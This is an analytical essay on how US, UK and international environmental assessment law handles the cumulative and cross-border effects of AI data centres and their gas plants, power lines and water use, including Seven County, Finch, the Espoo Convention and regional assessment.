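The leading case is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin, which now leaves by lorry. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railway lines, produced an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, of which Justice Sotomayor counted 600 as the report itself and the rest as appendices and replies to comments. The board estimated that the extra oil could add between 0.04% and 0.1% to global greenhouse gas emissions. It did not study the drilling or the refining in detail, because it regulates neither, and it approved the line in December 2021. The D.C. Circuit annulled the approval in 2023, partly because the board could foresee the drilling and refining.

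All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, gave two reasons. The first was that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on how long and how broad a study should be. Even if a statement is flawed, a court need not overturn the approval unless there is reason to think a better statement might have changed the agency's decision.

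The second was that the Act requires a study of the proposed project, and the board did not have to study projects "separate in time or place" from it. A project's own effects can still count if they appear far away or years later, as when run-off kills fish many miles downstream. But if the project leads to the construction or heavier use of a separate project, the agency may leave out the separate project's effects, even if it can foresee them. Kavanaugh's examples included a new pipeline that leads to a new power plant. He added that the board had no authority over oil wells or refineries.

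Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on the narrower ground that the board could not lawfully have acted on the missing information. Railways must carry any lawful cargo that a customer offers, so the board could not have used what others would do with the oil as a reason to refuse this railway. Sotomayor's general rule was that an agency with more authority to prevent harm has a greater duty to study it.

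The two opinions could produce different results for the campus with a separate gas plant next door. Under the majority's broader statements, the bureau need not study the plant, because it does not regulate power plants on private land. But it does decide whether the campus may use federal land. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), a commentary from the school's climate law centre, points out that the bureau must manage that land for the long-term public interest and can weigh distant effects in doing so. On Sotomayor's reasoning, it would probably have to study the plant. The commentary also argues that the majority's statements should apply only to agencies as powerless as the railway board. That reading fits the facts of the case, but the majority wrote in more general terms, which agencies are likely to rely on.

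### What the ruling leaves open

The case concerned indirect effects, and the justices did not decide whether agencies must study cumulative ones. In *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, Kranz and Perls (2025) suggest that the Court's emphasis on the proposed project could mean the Act does not require cumulative analysis.

Duinker and Greig's example of the stream provides a good argument against that conclusion. The second project harms the fish only because a neighbour is already pumping, so an agency that wants to know only that project's effect still has to find out about the neighbour. The Columbia commentary similarly notes that land agencies need to account for other people's actions to describe the baseline accurately.

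An older precedent, *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), also still stands. In that case, the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending before it at the same time and would have a cumulative impact on a region. This would seem to cover four data centres applying to the bureau in the same year, but not if each applied to a different agency.

The boundary of a single project is also uncertain. The majority cited the 1989 *Robertson* case and accepted that a housing development built next to a ski resort at the same time might be part of the same project, if both fall within the agency's authority. But *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025), published on the law professors' blog Legal Planet, notes that the housing in *Robertson* would have been on private land under state and local control. A challenger could still use the ski resort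 example to argue that a data centre campus and the gas plant next door are one project, but a judge would have to defer to an agency that reasonably disagreed.

### How agencies and courts have used it

Agencies have done well in court since the ruling. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* lists 13 later decisions by federal appeals courts. It counts ten as full wins for the agency and one as a partial win, gives no outcome for another, and excludes the last from its statistics because the majority did not rule on the Act. Its totals imply that agencies had fully won only about 60% of the decisions earlier in the year. The numbers are small, and the mix of cases affects the comparison. FERC accounts for four of the ten wins, and it won all eight of its cases in 2025, including those before the ruling.

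In the decision most relevant to AI, the D.C. Circuit (2025) upheld FERC's approval of a 32-mile pipeline to a new gas plant in Tennessee. The approval followed a 576-page environmental impact statement. According to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's blog, the court agreed that FERC did not have to treat the pipeline and the plant as connected actions, because FERC has no jurisdiction over power plants. The Climate Litigation Database reports that the court also described *Sabal Trail* as abrogated and said the era of "searching" review was over, "or at least it should be", in a conclusion that one of the three judges did not join.

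The Tennessee plant belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that had to review the plant under the same Act. A private company that builds a gas plant for a data centre has no such duty, so if FERC leaves the plant out of the pipeline study, there may be no general study of the plant.

The Interior Department went further than the railway board when it approved the expansion of the Bull Mountains coal mine in Montana in June 2025. Kranz and Perls report that the department said it did not have to analyse the effects of burning the coal because it does not control combustion. Yet the department was deciding whether the company could mine that coal. Sotomayor's test would excuse it from the analysis only if the law barred it from rejecting or changing the mine on the basis of those emissions.

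### The withdrawal of the federal rules

The first Trump administration repealed the 1978 definition of cumulative effects in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality revoked all of its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act, effective April 11. It confirmed the revocation on January 8 in its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

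An executive order had directed the council to propose the repeal, but there was also a legal reason. The D.C. Circuit had held in 2024 that the council never had the power to make binding rules, according to *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable. A different administration could therefore find it hard to restore the rules without new legislation.

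Each federal agency now relies on the National Environmental Policy Act, court decisions and its own procedures. The Act, as amended in 2023, requires agencies to study the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of a proposed action. In its February 2025 guidance, the Council on Environmental Quality pointed out that the Act does not use the term "cumulative effects". Even without that term, the foreseeable effect of a fourth data centre on an aquifer depends on the three already there.

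The change matters most at the Interior Department, which includes the Bureau of Land Management. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* reports that in February 2026 the department repealed more than 80% of its regulations under the Act, including the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts. It moved its policies into a handbook, which it can revise without a formal rule-making. The bureau could still study the combined effect of several campuses, but applicants who want a quick decision will ask it not to, and opponents can no longer cite a regulation that requires it.

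None of this changes state law. Minnesota's courts could still rule against Faribault over the Archer Datacenters site because that case arose under a state statute.

### The case for the narrow rule

Reviewers can only guess at many of the effects that a foreseeability rule covers. The railway board did not know which refineries would buy the oil, so it could not have said whose air would get worse. A data centre on the grid raises the same difficulty, because the power plants that respond to its demand change from hour to hour and will be different in ten years.

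A study also takes time and money, which are wasted if the agency cannot act on the findings. Other public bodies regulate wells and refineries and know more about them than a railway regulator does. If every agency had to study the whole chain, the regulators of the railway, the port and the pipeline might each write a chapter on the same refinery, and opponents could sue over any of those chapters.

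Such lawsuits can be slow. When the Supreme Court ruled, almost three and a half years after the board approved the railway, construction had not begun. Kavanaugh argued that agencies afraid of being sued write ever longer studies, and he listed data centres among the things that consequently become scarcer and more expensive. A commentary in Bloomberg Law calls litigation, and agencies' fear of it, the major cause of delay for the biggest infrastructure projects. (Two of its authors had represented a mining group in the case.)

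In reply, the Columbia commentary cites a study by Ruple and Race of 1,499 court cases, which found that only one in 450 decisions under the Act led to a lawsuit between 2001 and 2013. This does not settle the matter, because most of those decisions were about small projects, and a large gas plant is much more likely to end up in court than a new footpath.

The argument about guesswork is strong for the railway and fairly strong for the grid, but weak for a gas plant that a company builds to serve one campus. The contract specifies the plant's size, fuel, site and customer, so an engineer could quickly estimate its emissions. The argument about other regulators also needs checking in each case. In a state such as Texas, which has no general environmental review law, the plant's main environmental approval may be an air permit, which does not cover its water use, its noise or the gas wells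 that supply it.

### Paterson's critique

Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that the Court has replaced a test of cause with a test of jurisdiction, and thinks this erodes cumulative analysis in particular. Developers used to avoid review by dividing a project into pieces, and agencies can now get the same result by dividing its effects according to who regulates them, so that no agency has to add up the total.

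Paterson's main example is Keystone XL, a pipeline that would have brought crude oil from Alberta into the United States. The State Department, which had to approve the border crossing, estimated in a 2014 study that the oil would emit about 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year from extraction to final use. In a later study, burning the fuel accounted for 61% to 79% of the total. In 2018 a court ordered further work on the combined emissions of Keystone XL and another pipeline, the Alberta Clipper. On Paterson's reading, the 2025 ruling would have made nearly all of this analysis optional, requiring it for little more than building the pipeline and pumping the oil.

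The example is less clear than Paterson suggests. The State Department had to judge whether the pipeline was in the national interest, a much broader question than whether to license a railway, and President Obama rejected the project in 2015 partly on climate grounds. The government could plainly act on the information, so under Sotomayor's test there would be a good case for requiring it. Paterson also says in places that the ruling "forecloses" such analysis, but the ruling only makes the analysis optional. Still, an agency under pressure to approve a project quickly has little reason to do optional work, so the practical difference may be small.

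Paterson's other objection is that public disclosure does not depend on control. A study that cannot change one agency's decision might still inform a state air regulator, a legislature or people deciding whether to buy a house nearby. I think this is the best answer to the complaint about useless studies, but it has no obvious limit, because more information could always be useful to someone.

Kavanaugh's reasoning about causation can also be challenged. He borrowed the idea of proximate cause from tort law and said that a separate project breaks the chain of causation. Legal Planet replies that a landlord who refuses to repair a tenant's lock may be liable for a later burglary, even though the burglar made a separate decision.

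An agency can also count a separate project's benefits while omitting its harms. The railway board found that the line's transport and economic benefits outweighed its environmental impacts. Many of those benefits would have come from selling more oil, and the board had not fully studied the harm from producing it. Judges objected to similar accounting in the Idaho logging road case.

### The British alternative

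The UK Supreme Court came close to the opposite rule in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). The council had allowed a company to produce oil from six wells at Horse Hill. The company's environmental statement covered about 140,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases from the site but left out the burning of the oil, which would release more than 10 million tonnes. The judges held, by three votes to two, that the council had acted unlawfully.

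Lord Leggatt, for the majority, relied on both sides' agreement that the oil would inevitably be burned. He held that refining it first did not break the causal chain, and that it did not matter that it would be burned elsewhere. One purpose of assessment is to let the public know what a decision will lead to, and he held that assessment could serve that purpose even though the council had no control over motorists. Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that emissions of this kind were a matter for national policy and that a county council was badly placed to judge them.

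The ruling did not forbid the wells, but courts have since set aside approvals for a coal mine in Cumbria and two North Sea oil and gas fields because nobody had assessed the effects of burning the fuel.

*Finch* concerned a product leaving the site, whereas a data centre brings electricity in. Its reasoning applies fairly well to a dedicated gas plant, because nobody could seriously dispute that the plant will burn gas to run the campus. It applies less well to grid electricity, because people can reasonably disagree about which power stations would meet the extra demand and how quickly the grid will become cleaner.

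### Gas plants, power lines and chip factories

Companies are planning many dedicated gas plants in the United States. *The Power Behind AI* (2026), by the advocacy group Environmental Integrity Project, counts 74. The research firm BloombergNEF tracks 99, according to Business Report's *Data centers need power now. Natural gas is filling the gap*. Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity* gives a third estimate, by the research firm Cleanview.

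| Estimate | What it covers | Capacity (gigawatts) | Emissions (million tonnes a year) | Emissions per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Integrity Project | 74 plants | 143 | about 600 (662 million US tons) | 4.2 |
| BloombergNEF | 99 plants | 126 | 318 | 2.5 |
| Cleanview | about 60 data centres | 97 | more than 200 | more than 2.1 |

The estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about how heavily the plants will run. If gas plants emit 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, one gigawatt of capacity running at full output all year would release 3.5 million tonnes. At that rate, the BloombergNEF figure corresponds to running at about 72% of capacity and Cleanview's minimum to about 59%. The Environmental Integrity Project's figure is higher than full output would produce, so it is probably based on less efficient engines or the maximum emissions that permits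 would allow.

The lower figures are more realistic. The International Energy Agency calculates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the demand it serves, which would limit the plants to running at 59% to 77% of capacity on average.

All three totals are based on companies building everything they have proposed. Fortune (2026) reports that the BloombergNEF plants could raise emissions from US electricity by 20%, but that some of the projects are unlikely to be built. At BloombergNEF's rate of emissions per gigawatt, the 15 to 27 gigawatts that the International Energy Agency expects by 2030 would release roughly 38 to 68 million tonnes a year. Some of this would replace emissions from the grid, because a campus without its own plant would draw power from elsewhere.

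Even the lower range is a lot of pollution, and federal agencies have no general duty to study it. A gas plant on private land may need nothing from them except a permit to fill a wetland, or approval for the pipeline that supplies it. After the Tennessee decision, FERC can approve the pipeline without analysing the plant. The state will usually require an air permit for each plant, but its officials will check limits on local pollution, not the plants' combined effect on the climate. The plants can also be concentrated in a few states. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that seven planned for Pennsylvania would together raise the state's greenhouse gas emissions 24% above their 2022 level.

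An agency reviewing a power line across federal land must study the towers, the cleared strip and the birds that might hit the wires, but it can leave out the power station at one end and the data centre at the other. Reason's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025), a law blog's first reading of the ruling, expected it to ease the burden on pipelines and power lines "at least at the margins". This would also help lines that carry wind and solar power. If a new line let a campus close its gas engines, a study limited to the line would leave out the main environmental benefit.

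Chip factories come under the Act mainly when they take federal money, and in October 2024 Congress exempted some of those. When there is a review, the agency has to examine the factory's own water use and chemicals, but not the data centres that will use the chips, because those are separate projects. A foreseeability rule would not change this much. Lord Leggatt contrasted oil, which people burn, with steel, which goes into many products, and chips are more like steel. But if a utility plans a new gas plant because a chip factory has asked for the power, the agency can identify the plant and estimate its emissions, though under the 2025 ruling it may not have to.

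## Harms that cross borders

The 2025 railway ruling lets US agencies leave out harm that another body regulates. National and state borders have a similar effect almost everywhere. The government that approves a data centre collects the taxes and can take credit for the jobs, but some of the people who breathe the exhaust or lose water live elsewhere, pay that government no taxes and cannot vote it out.

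Suppose a campus brings its host country benefits worth $100 million a year and causes harm worth $150 million, 60% of it across the border. The host bears only $60 million of the harm, so it has a net gain of $40 million and good reason to approve the project, even though the two countries together lose $50 million. If B is the benefit, H the total harm and s the share that falls abroad, the host gains whenever B > (1 − s)H, but the countries together gain only when B > H. A better assessment does not change the host's incentive by itself, because the host can read an accurate account of its neighbour's losses and still approve.

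Borders also make it harder to add up the harms, because each country keeps its own register of water licences and its own list of planned projects, and usually no single office has them all. How much this matters depends on how the harm spreads.

| Situation | Example | What an assessor needs | Usual legal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source harms a neighbour | A gas plant just upwind of a foreign town | Data on air and health across the border | Notification and consultation |
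| Sources in several countries share a river or air basin | Data centres, farms and cities pumping from one river | Every country's withdrawals and a limit for the whole river | A joint commission or regional treaty |
| Emissions everywhere warm the planet | Carbon dioxide from a campus's power supply | The world total and a rule for dividing it | Climate treaties |

Two governments can bargain over a single gas plant. When several share a river, each can blame the others' pumping. Almost any single project looks trivial as a contributor to climate change. A 500-megawatt campus running on gas, for example, would add only about 0.005% to the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy.

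### The Espoo Convention, step by step

The main treaty on environmental assessment across borders is the Espoo Convention, which governments adopted in Espoo, Finland, in 1991. It took effect in 1997 and has 45 parties, mostly European. The current text is in the *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose members also include Canada, the United States and the Central Asian states.

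1. The country planning a project notifies any country it may harm, no later than it informs its own public.
2. The neighbour replies by a stated date. If it declines to take part or does not answer, its rights under the later steps lapse.
3. The planning country prepares the assessment, which must cover reasonable alternatives, the option of not building, and gaps in knowledge. The neighbour supplies data about its own environment, and people in the affected areas on both sides may comment.
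4. The two governments consult on alternatives, mitigation and monitoring.
5. The planning country takes "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the consultations, makes its decision, and sends the neighbour its reasons.

The neighbouring country cannot veto the project. It can ask for monitoring once the project is running, and for further talks if important new information emerges before work starts. If it was never notified, it can demand information. If the two governments then disagree about whether serious harm is likely, either can refer the question to three experts, who normally give a non-binding opinion within two months.

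### Whether the convention covers data centres

The duty to notify applies when a project is on the convention's list and is likely to cause significant harm across a border. Data centres are not on the list, but several things that serve them are:

- power stations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more
- nuclear power stations
- overhead lines of at least 220 kilovolts and more than 15 kilometres
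- schemes that pump 10 billion litres or more of groundwater a year

Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid put the efficiency of a combined-cycle gas plant at about 45%, so 300 megawatts of heat corresponds to roughly 135 megawatts of electricity. A 500-megawatt campus with its own gas plant would easily exceed that. The same campus on grid power would be covered only if it needed a long new power line. The groundwater limit is also high, nearly twice the maximum that Google's first design for Santiago would have pumped.

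The Espoo Convention's list of activities covers some parts of a data-centre campus but not others. A neighbouring country could therefore receive a full study of the gas plant and nothing about the data halls, their cooling water or the backup engines. Some countries apply the convention to a longer list, according to UNECE's public guide, *The right to have your voice heard and the Espoo Convention*.

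For an unlisted project such as a data centre, the neighbouring country can insist on talks about whether to treat it as listed. The criteria include how close the project is to the border and whether it would add a load that the environment cannot carry. The second criterion is close to a test of cumulative harm, because applying it requires knowing the existing load. But the neighbour cannot insist on an assessment, because both governments must agree before the convention applies and the expert inquiry is open only for listed projects.

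The convention also lets countries protect industrial secrets and national security. This could matter a good deal because governments have begun to treat data centres as strategic assets, as Britain did when it designated them critical national infrastructure in 2024.

The convention's membership is also limited. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so it does not apply between the United States and Canada, which has ratified it. In 2001 the parties agreed to admit countries from outside the region once every state that was then a party had accepted the change. In June 2026 the EU was still urging Britain and Armenia to ratify the 2001 change, according to the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026). Countries such as Malaysia and Chile, which are attracting many data centres, cannot yet join.

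### How well countries have complied

A committee of the parties reviews compliance, and its cases show how slowly the convention works when a government does not cooperate. In 2004 Ukraine began work on the Bystroe canal, a shipping channel through the Danube delta near the Romanian border. Experts appointed under the convention concluded in 2006 that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border. UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023) found Ukraine still in breach 17 years later. The committee made allowance for the war and for a 2022 agreement between Ukraine and Romania.

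The same report covers a gold mine near the Hungarian border and Ukraine's decision to keep two old reactors running at Rivne. Austria was still waiting for the final decision on the reactors. The mine is the most useful precedent for data centres. The committee was unsure whether the mine was on the list, but still held that Ukraine was in breach because there was no evidence that it had entered the talks Hungary was entitled to.

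The committee also takes a broad view of when a country must notify its neighbours, holding that "notification is necessary unless a significant adverse transboundary impact can be excluded". It applied this rule to a planned tourist resort in the Ukrainian mountains, 78 kilometres from the nearest border, because a river linked the site to Hungary and Romania. A country might likewise have to notify its neighbours about a data centre that far upstream.

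The security exception is harder to overcome. When Belarus complained about Poland's barrier through the Białowieża Forest, Poland replied that the convention did not cover it and that national security took precedence in any case. In June 2026 the Council of the European Union recorded the EU's full support for Poland's border defences and its view that the exception applies to such projects. Poland has serious reasons, since Belarus had been pushing migrants across that border. But a government could make a weaker version of the same argument for a data centre that does some military work.

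These cases make ordinary practice look worse than it is, because the committee mostly sees disputes. The Netherlands, for example, consulted ten countries about keeping its Borssele nuclear plant open after 2033. The convention seems to work reasonably well between governments that want good relations, and poorly otherwise.

### From Pulp Mills to the climate opinion

Countries outside the convention still have duties under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. The leading case is *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), in which Argentina sued Uruguay at the International Court of Justice over two mills on the river between them. Uruguay had authorised the mills without first going through the river commission the two countries had set up by treaty. The court held that this broke Uruguay's duty to inform and negotiate. It did not find that the one mill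 built had polluted the river unlawfully, and it let that mill keep running.

The judgment matters more for its general rule that international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project could seriously harm a shared resource. The court said that a state that skips the assessment has not taken due care, but it left the content of the assessment to each state's own law. A state whose law ignores cumulative effects could therefore argue that it had complied.

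The court narrowed that gap in its July 2025 opinion on states' duties over climate change, reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). It said that significant harm can come from the combined acts of several states and private companies, even when nobody can work out each state's share, and that states must therefore assess the possible cumulative effects of the activities they plan or permit. The California judges in the Hanford case had reasoned similarly about air pollution in a single valley.

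The court was more flexible on greenhouse gases. It accepted that the risk comes from total emissions rather than any one source, so states may reasonably use general procedures to assess the emissions of many activities together. But it said that "particularly significant" projects need their own assessments, and did not give a numerical threshold. A government could fairly assess the emissions of small data centres as a group, but this would be harder to justify for a campus that adds more than a million tonnes a year.

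Two of the judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, went further. They wrote that assessments of new coal, oil and gas projects must count the emissions from burning the fuel, according to *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* by IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. That requirement would help with the gas field that supplies a campus, but it doesn't directly address the campus itself.

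The ICJ's climate opinion is advisory, so no state can be held in breach of it. Its authority comes from the customary rules it describes, which apply even to states that leave the climate treaties. IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* cites the US, which withdrew from the Paris Agreement, as an example. Enforcement is limited because the court can hear a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

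### Why few treaties deal with cumulative effects

Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, searched the texts of environmental treaties for provisions on cumulative effects in project assessment. They found such provisions in only ten agreements, which together bind 102 of the 195 countries studied. None of the ten defines cumulative effects, and most mention them only as something the written assessment should contain, not as a factor in deciding whether a project needs an assessment. The Espoo Convention itself does not mention cumulative effects for individual projects, though a later protocol does for plans and programmes.

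National laws do better at covering cumulative effects, and Nelson and Shirley found provisions on them in 113 such laws. The Espoo Convention appears to leave the details of an assessment to national law. This works if the country planning a project has such a provision and applies it to harm abroad. Otherwise, officials may assess the project in isolation, find no significant effect across the border, and never notify the neighbouring country.

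Most of the ten agreements cover one region, such as the Baltic Sea, the Carpathian Mountains or Antarctica. Nelson and Shirley see this as a strength, because a study can follow the region's natural limits. A global treaty cannot set one limit for every river.

Governments also supplement treaty texts with agreed guidelines and resolutions. Hamman examined these for the World Heritage Convention and the Ramsar Convention on wetlands, neither of which mentions cumulative effects in its text. Ramsar's guidelines were taken from the biodiversity treaty in 2002 and updated in 2008. World Heritage has separate guidelines, which draw partly on the work of specialists in historic buildings. Hamman found the resulting guidance ambiguous and fragmented. An official deciding on a data centre upstream of a wetland protected under both treaties would have to reconcile two sets of guidance, with little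 help in deciding how much more water the wetland could lose.

These procedures are least suited to worldwide harm. The Espoo Convention excludes effects that are "exclusively" global; otherwise, countries would have to notify nearly 200 governments about every large power station. In 2009 and 2010, the Federated States of Micronesia asked to take part in the Czech assessment of a plan to rebuild a large coal plant on the other side of the world. The Czech government approved the plant anyway, on the condition that some of its emissions be offset. Nelson and Shirley think that such claims could bring new voices into assessment. A national or worldwide limit on greenhouse gases would do far more than notification.

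### Power grids and shared water

A data centre can cause pollution in another state without anyone planning it, because electricity grids cross borders. When demand rises in one state, the grid operator uses the cheapest available power station that the lines can reach, which may be two states away if the lines have room. If they are full, a more expensive plant nearby has to run instead. An assessor who doesn't know which lines are congested can therefore misjudge where the pollution will occur, and a new line can change the location.

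A dispute in Maryland shows what this can mean on the ground. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C., approved a package of new power lines in 2023. Its reasons were the growth of data centres, mostly in northern Virginia, and the closure of old power stations. One of the lines, the Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project, would run for 67 miles through three Maryland counties, where farmers and other landowners have fought it. Virginia's Loudoun County collects tax on the servers, and Maryland would get much of the new line. Maryland would also benefit, since it imports around 40% of its electricity and has lost power stations of its own. But the decisions to approve the data centres were made in Virginia, one building at a time, and no Maryland official had a say in them. (Exhaust can cross a state line more directly, as residents near Memphis say of xAI's turbines in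 Mississippi.)

Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and the country imported about a seventh of its electricity supply, mostly from Great Britain. Some of the emissions from powering Irish data centres therefore came from British power stations, though no single data centre caused a measurable change at any of them. United Nations accounting rules assign those emissions to Britain, so Ireland's reported emissions are lower than they would be if it had generated the power itself.

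Ireland now links new data-centre connections to new generating capacity, according to *Datacentres threaten electricity system resilience, warns UNECE, calling for strategic policy integration*, a summary by the UN's information centre for western Europe. This may bring more gas plants, but it also puts their pollution in Ireland, where officials have to assess it. UNECE, which hosts the Espoo Convention, calls environmental regulation of data centres fragmented and wants it to cover cumulative impacts where facilities cluster.

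Secrecy makes cumulative harms even harder to add up. Large data centres in the EU must report their energy and water use to the authorities, but EU rules keep the figures for individual sites confidential. A national total is of little use to a Dutch water manager who wants to know how much water German data centres take from the Rhine. According to The Journal, an Irish news site, Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope led the campaign to change the transparency rules. Lawyers told its reporters that the secrecy may breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information.

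Shared rivers and lakes need a joint account of water use, and the Great Lakes have one. Since 2008, a compact has bound the eight US states around the lakes, and Ontario and Quebec follow a parallel agreement. A state must notify the others before it approves a new use that would consume 5 million gallons (19 million litres) a day or more. Seven data centres that each consumed 750,000 gallons a day, the amount expected at the Imperial County site, would together exceed this threshold, but none would require notification alone. The compact also makes its members responsible for assessing the cumulative effect of all withdrawals and losses at least every five years, though an assessment may come after several data centres have opened.

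### Whether strict review only moves the harm

Developers can often choose among many places, and governments compete to attract them. More than 30 US states offer tax breaks for data centres. In 2019 the Virginia legislature's audit commission estimated that 90% of the investment by companies that received the state's tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Rucci moved his project only a short way down the road when the city of Imperial asked for a review. A government that insists on a long assessment may therefore lose the taxes and jobs while the same servers run and pollute somewhere else.

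Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were using so much land and power, and began accepting a few again in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. The research firm DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts of data centre capacity there in 2021 and more than 1,000 by 2024, including sites under construction and planned. Cheap land and the AI boom would have brought some of these data centres to Johor anyway, but many companies said they had come because Singapore was full.

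The move from Singapore to Malaysia probably raised emissions. Singapore's grid runs mostly on gas and releases about 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, compared with roughly 750 in peninsular Malaysia, which burns a lot of coal. Bitcoin miners also moved abroad after China banned mining in 2021, going to Kazakhstan, the United States and elsewhere. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (De Vries et al., 2022) estimated that the renewable share of their electricity fell from about 42% to 25% during the move.

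Even so, refusing a project can reduce world emissions if only some of the refused capacity gets built abroad. Let a be the emissions per unit of electricity at home, b the emissions per unit abroad, and m the share of the refused capacity that moves. World emissions fall if m × b is less than a. With average emission factors for Singapore (home) and Malaysia (abroad), they fall if less than about 53% moves. If gas plants met the extra demand in both countries, emissions would fall unless nearly everything moved. Nobody knows the true share, but demand for AI computing is now so strong that it could well be above half.

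Both examples involve bans, which are much harsher than a requirement to study a project. Evidence about ordinary environmental rules is more reassuring. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed it in 2017 and found that strict rules had some effect on where companies traded and invested, mostly in energy-intensive industries, but the effect was small compared with that of factors such as transport costs and workforce quality. Data centres are energy-intensive, so they may be more sensitive than most industries. But developers' main difficulty at present is finding power, and a six-month assessment would add little delay to a project that has to wait three years for a grid connection.

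The objection is weakest for local harm, because the damage a data centre does depends on where it is built. An assessment serves its purpose if it leads a project to a better site. If the fourth data centre in the earlier aquifer example moved to an aquifer with water to spare, the first aquifer would stay within its limit and the second might suffer no detectable harm.

The case for assessing harms across borders is strongest where a data centre refused in one country moves to a site in another that shares the same river. Under a 1962 agreement, Singapore may take up to 250 million gallons (about 1.1 billion litres) a day from the Johor River in Malaysia until 2061. Data centres that Singapore turned away could move to Johor and compete for water there, and Singapore would collect no tax from them. Johor has become stricter too. It has rejected many applications, and in late 2025 it stopped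 approving the types of data centre that use the most water.

Lenders can apply the same standard on both sides of a border. Many banks follow the Equator Principles, a set of environmental rules, when they finance large projects. The Equator Principles' *Guidance Application of the EPs for Data Centre Projects* (2026) now covers this industry. Smaller developers therefore gain less by looking for a lenient government, but the largest technology companies can often pay for construction without such loans.

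Neighbouring governments can do more by agreeing on a common threshold for notification. The Espoo Convention already encourages its parties to set their own thresholds, monitor jointly and carry out joint assessments. Two countries that share a river could agree to notify each other of any data centre above, say, 50 megawatts. They could also count all such projects against a single limit on water withdrawals, so that a developer would gain nothing by moving to the other bank.

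## Assessing a region or a whole sector before permitting its projects

In a strategic or regional assessment, a public body studies a plan, a sector or a whole area before it decides on individual projects. It works out how much building to expect and what limit to set. Two countries that share a river need that work done before they can hold all the data centres on it to one limit. An EU directive of 2001 requires a strategic assessment for many public plans. US federal agencies call the resulting document a programmatic environmental impact statement, New York calls it a generic one, and Wisconsin calls it a strategic analysis.

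US federal law seldom requires an agency to assess a whole region or sector. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, environmental groups wanted a single study of coal development across the northern Great Plains. The Supreme Court refused to order it because the government had no plan for the region. Companies were proposing mines there one at a time, much as they now propose data centres.

### How it works on one aquifer

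Officials first choose whether to study an area or a sector. An area works well for a resource with natural boundaries, such as an aquifer or an air basin, and a sector works better for the load on a state's grid. Officials then write several growth scenarios and estimate the total stress under each. They use those totals to set conditions, and projects that meet them can go ahead with a shorter review. US lawyers call this last step tiering.

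The hypothetical aquifer from earlier can supply 10 billion litres a year, and farms and a town already pump 8 billion. A drier climate may cut the supply to 9 billion. A data centre that cools by evaporation uses 0.6 billion litres a year, and one with closed-loop cooling, which recirculates its water, uses 0.05 billion.

| Scenario | New data centres | Total pumping with evaporative cooling (billion litres a year) | Total pumping with closed-loop cooling |
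|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 2 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Medium growth | 6 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Fast growth | 15 | 17.0 | 8.75 |

Evaporative cooling exceeds the lower limit even if only two data centres are built. Closed-loop cooling stays under that limit in every scenario, so officials can require it without knowing which scenario will occur.

They can also calculate the condition directly. If L is the limit, E is existing use and n is the number of new data centres, each can take at most (L − E)/n. If L is 9 billion litres, E is 8 billion and n is 15, each can take about 0.067 billion litres. A developer who stays below this figure would need to study only site-specific effects, such as noise at the nearest house. A developer who wants more water could do a full assessment or pay a farm to pump less.

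Officials would have to repeat the exercise for electricity before setting the condition, because closed-loop cooling can use much more of it. In *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, Randolph (2026) quotes the researcher Eric Sjöstedt, who warns against a "blanket solution" because the effects of data centres vary widely with location, power source and cooling system.

### Why governments should do it

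Duinker and Greig want governments to do this work, and Olagunju and colleagues largely agree. Several of the six problems Duinker and Greig found with project-level study come from leaving assessment to developers. A government can order every company to disclose its plans. It can justify years of research on an aquifer because every later application will use the results. It can also consider putting the next ten data centres in another river basin, which no applicant is likely to propose.

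However, a government that wants the industry can choose scenarios that favor it, so it matters which office runs the study. New York gave the job to the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, and asked its economic development agency only for guidance on what host communities should receive in return.

### The Great Barrier Reef, Melbourne and Nevada

Australia's strategic assessment of the Great Barrier Reef is one of the largest completed to date. In 2011 the World Heritage Committee asked for a study of the whole site because it was alarmed that Australia had approved gas export plants inside the protected area. The federal marine park authority studied the sea, the state of Queensland studied the coast, and both published final reports in 2014. They found the northern third of the reef in good condition and much of the rest in decline. Climate change, coastal development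 and polluted run-off from farms were among the main causes.

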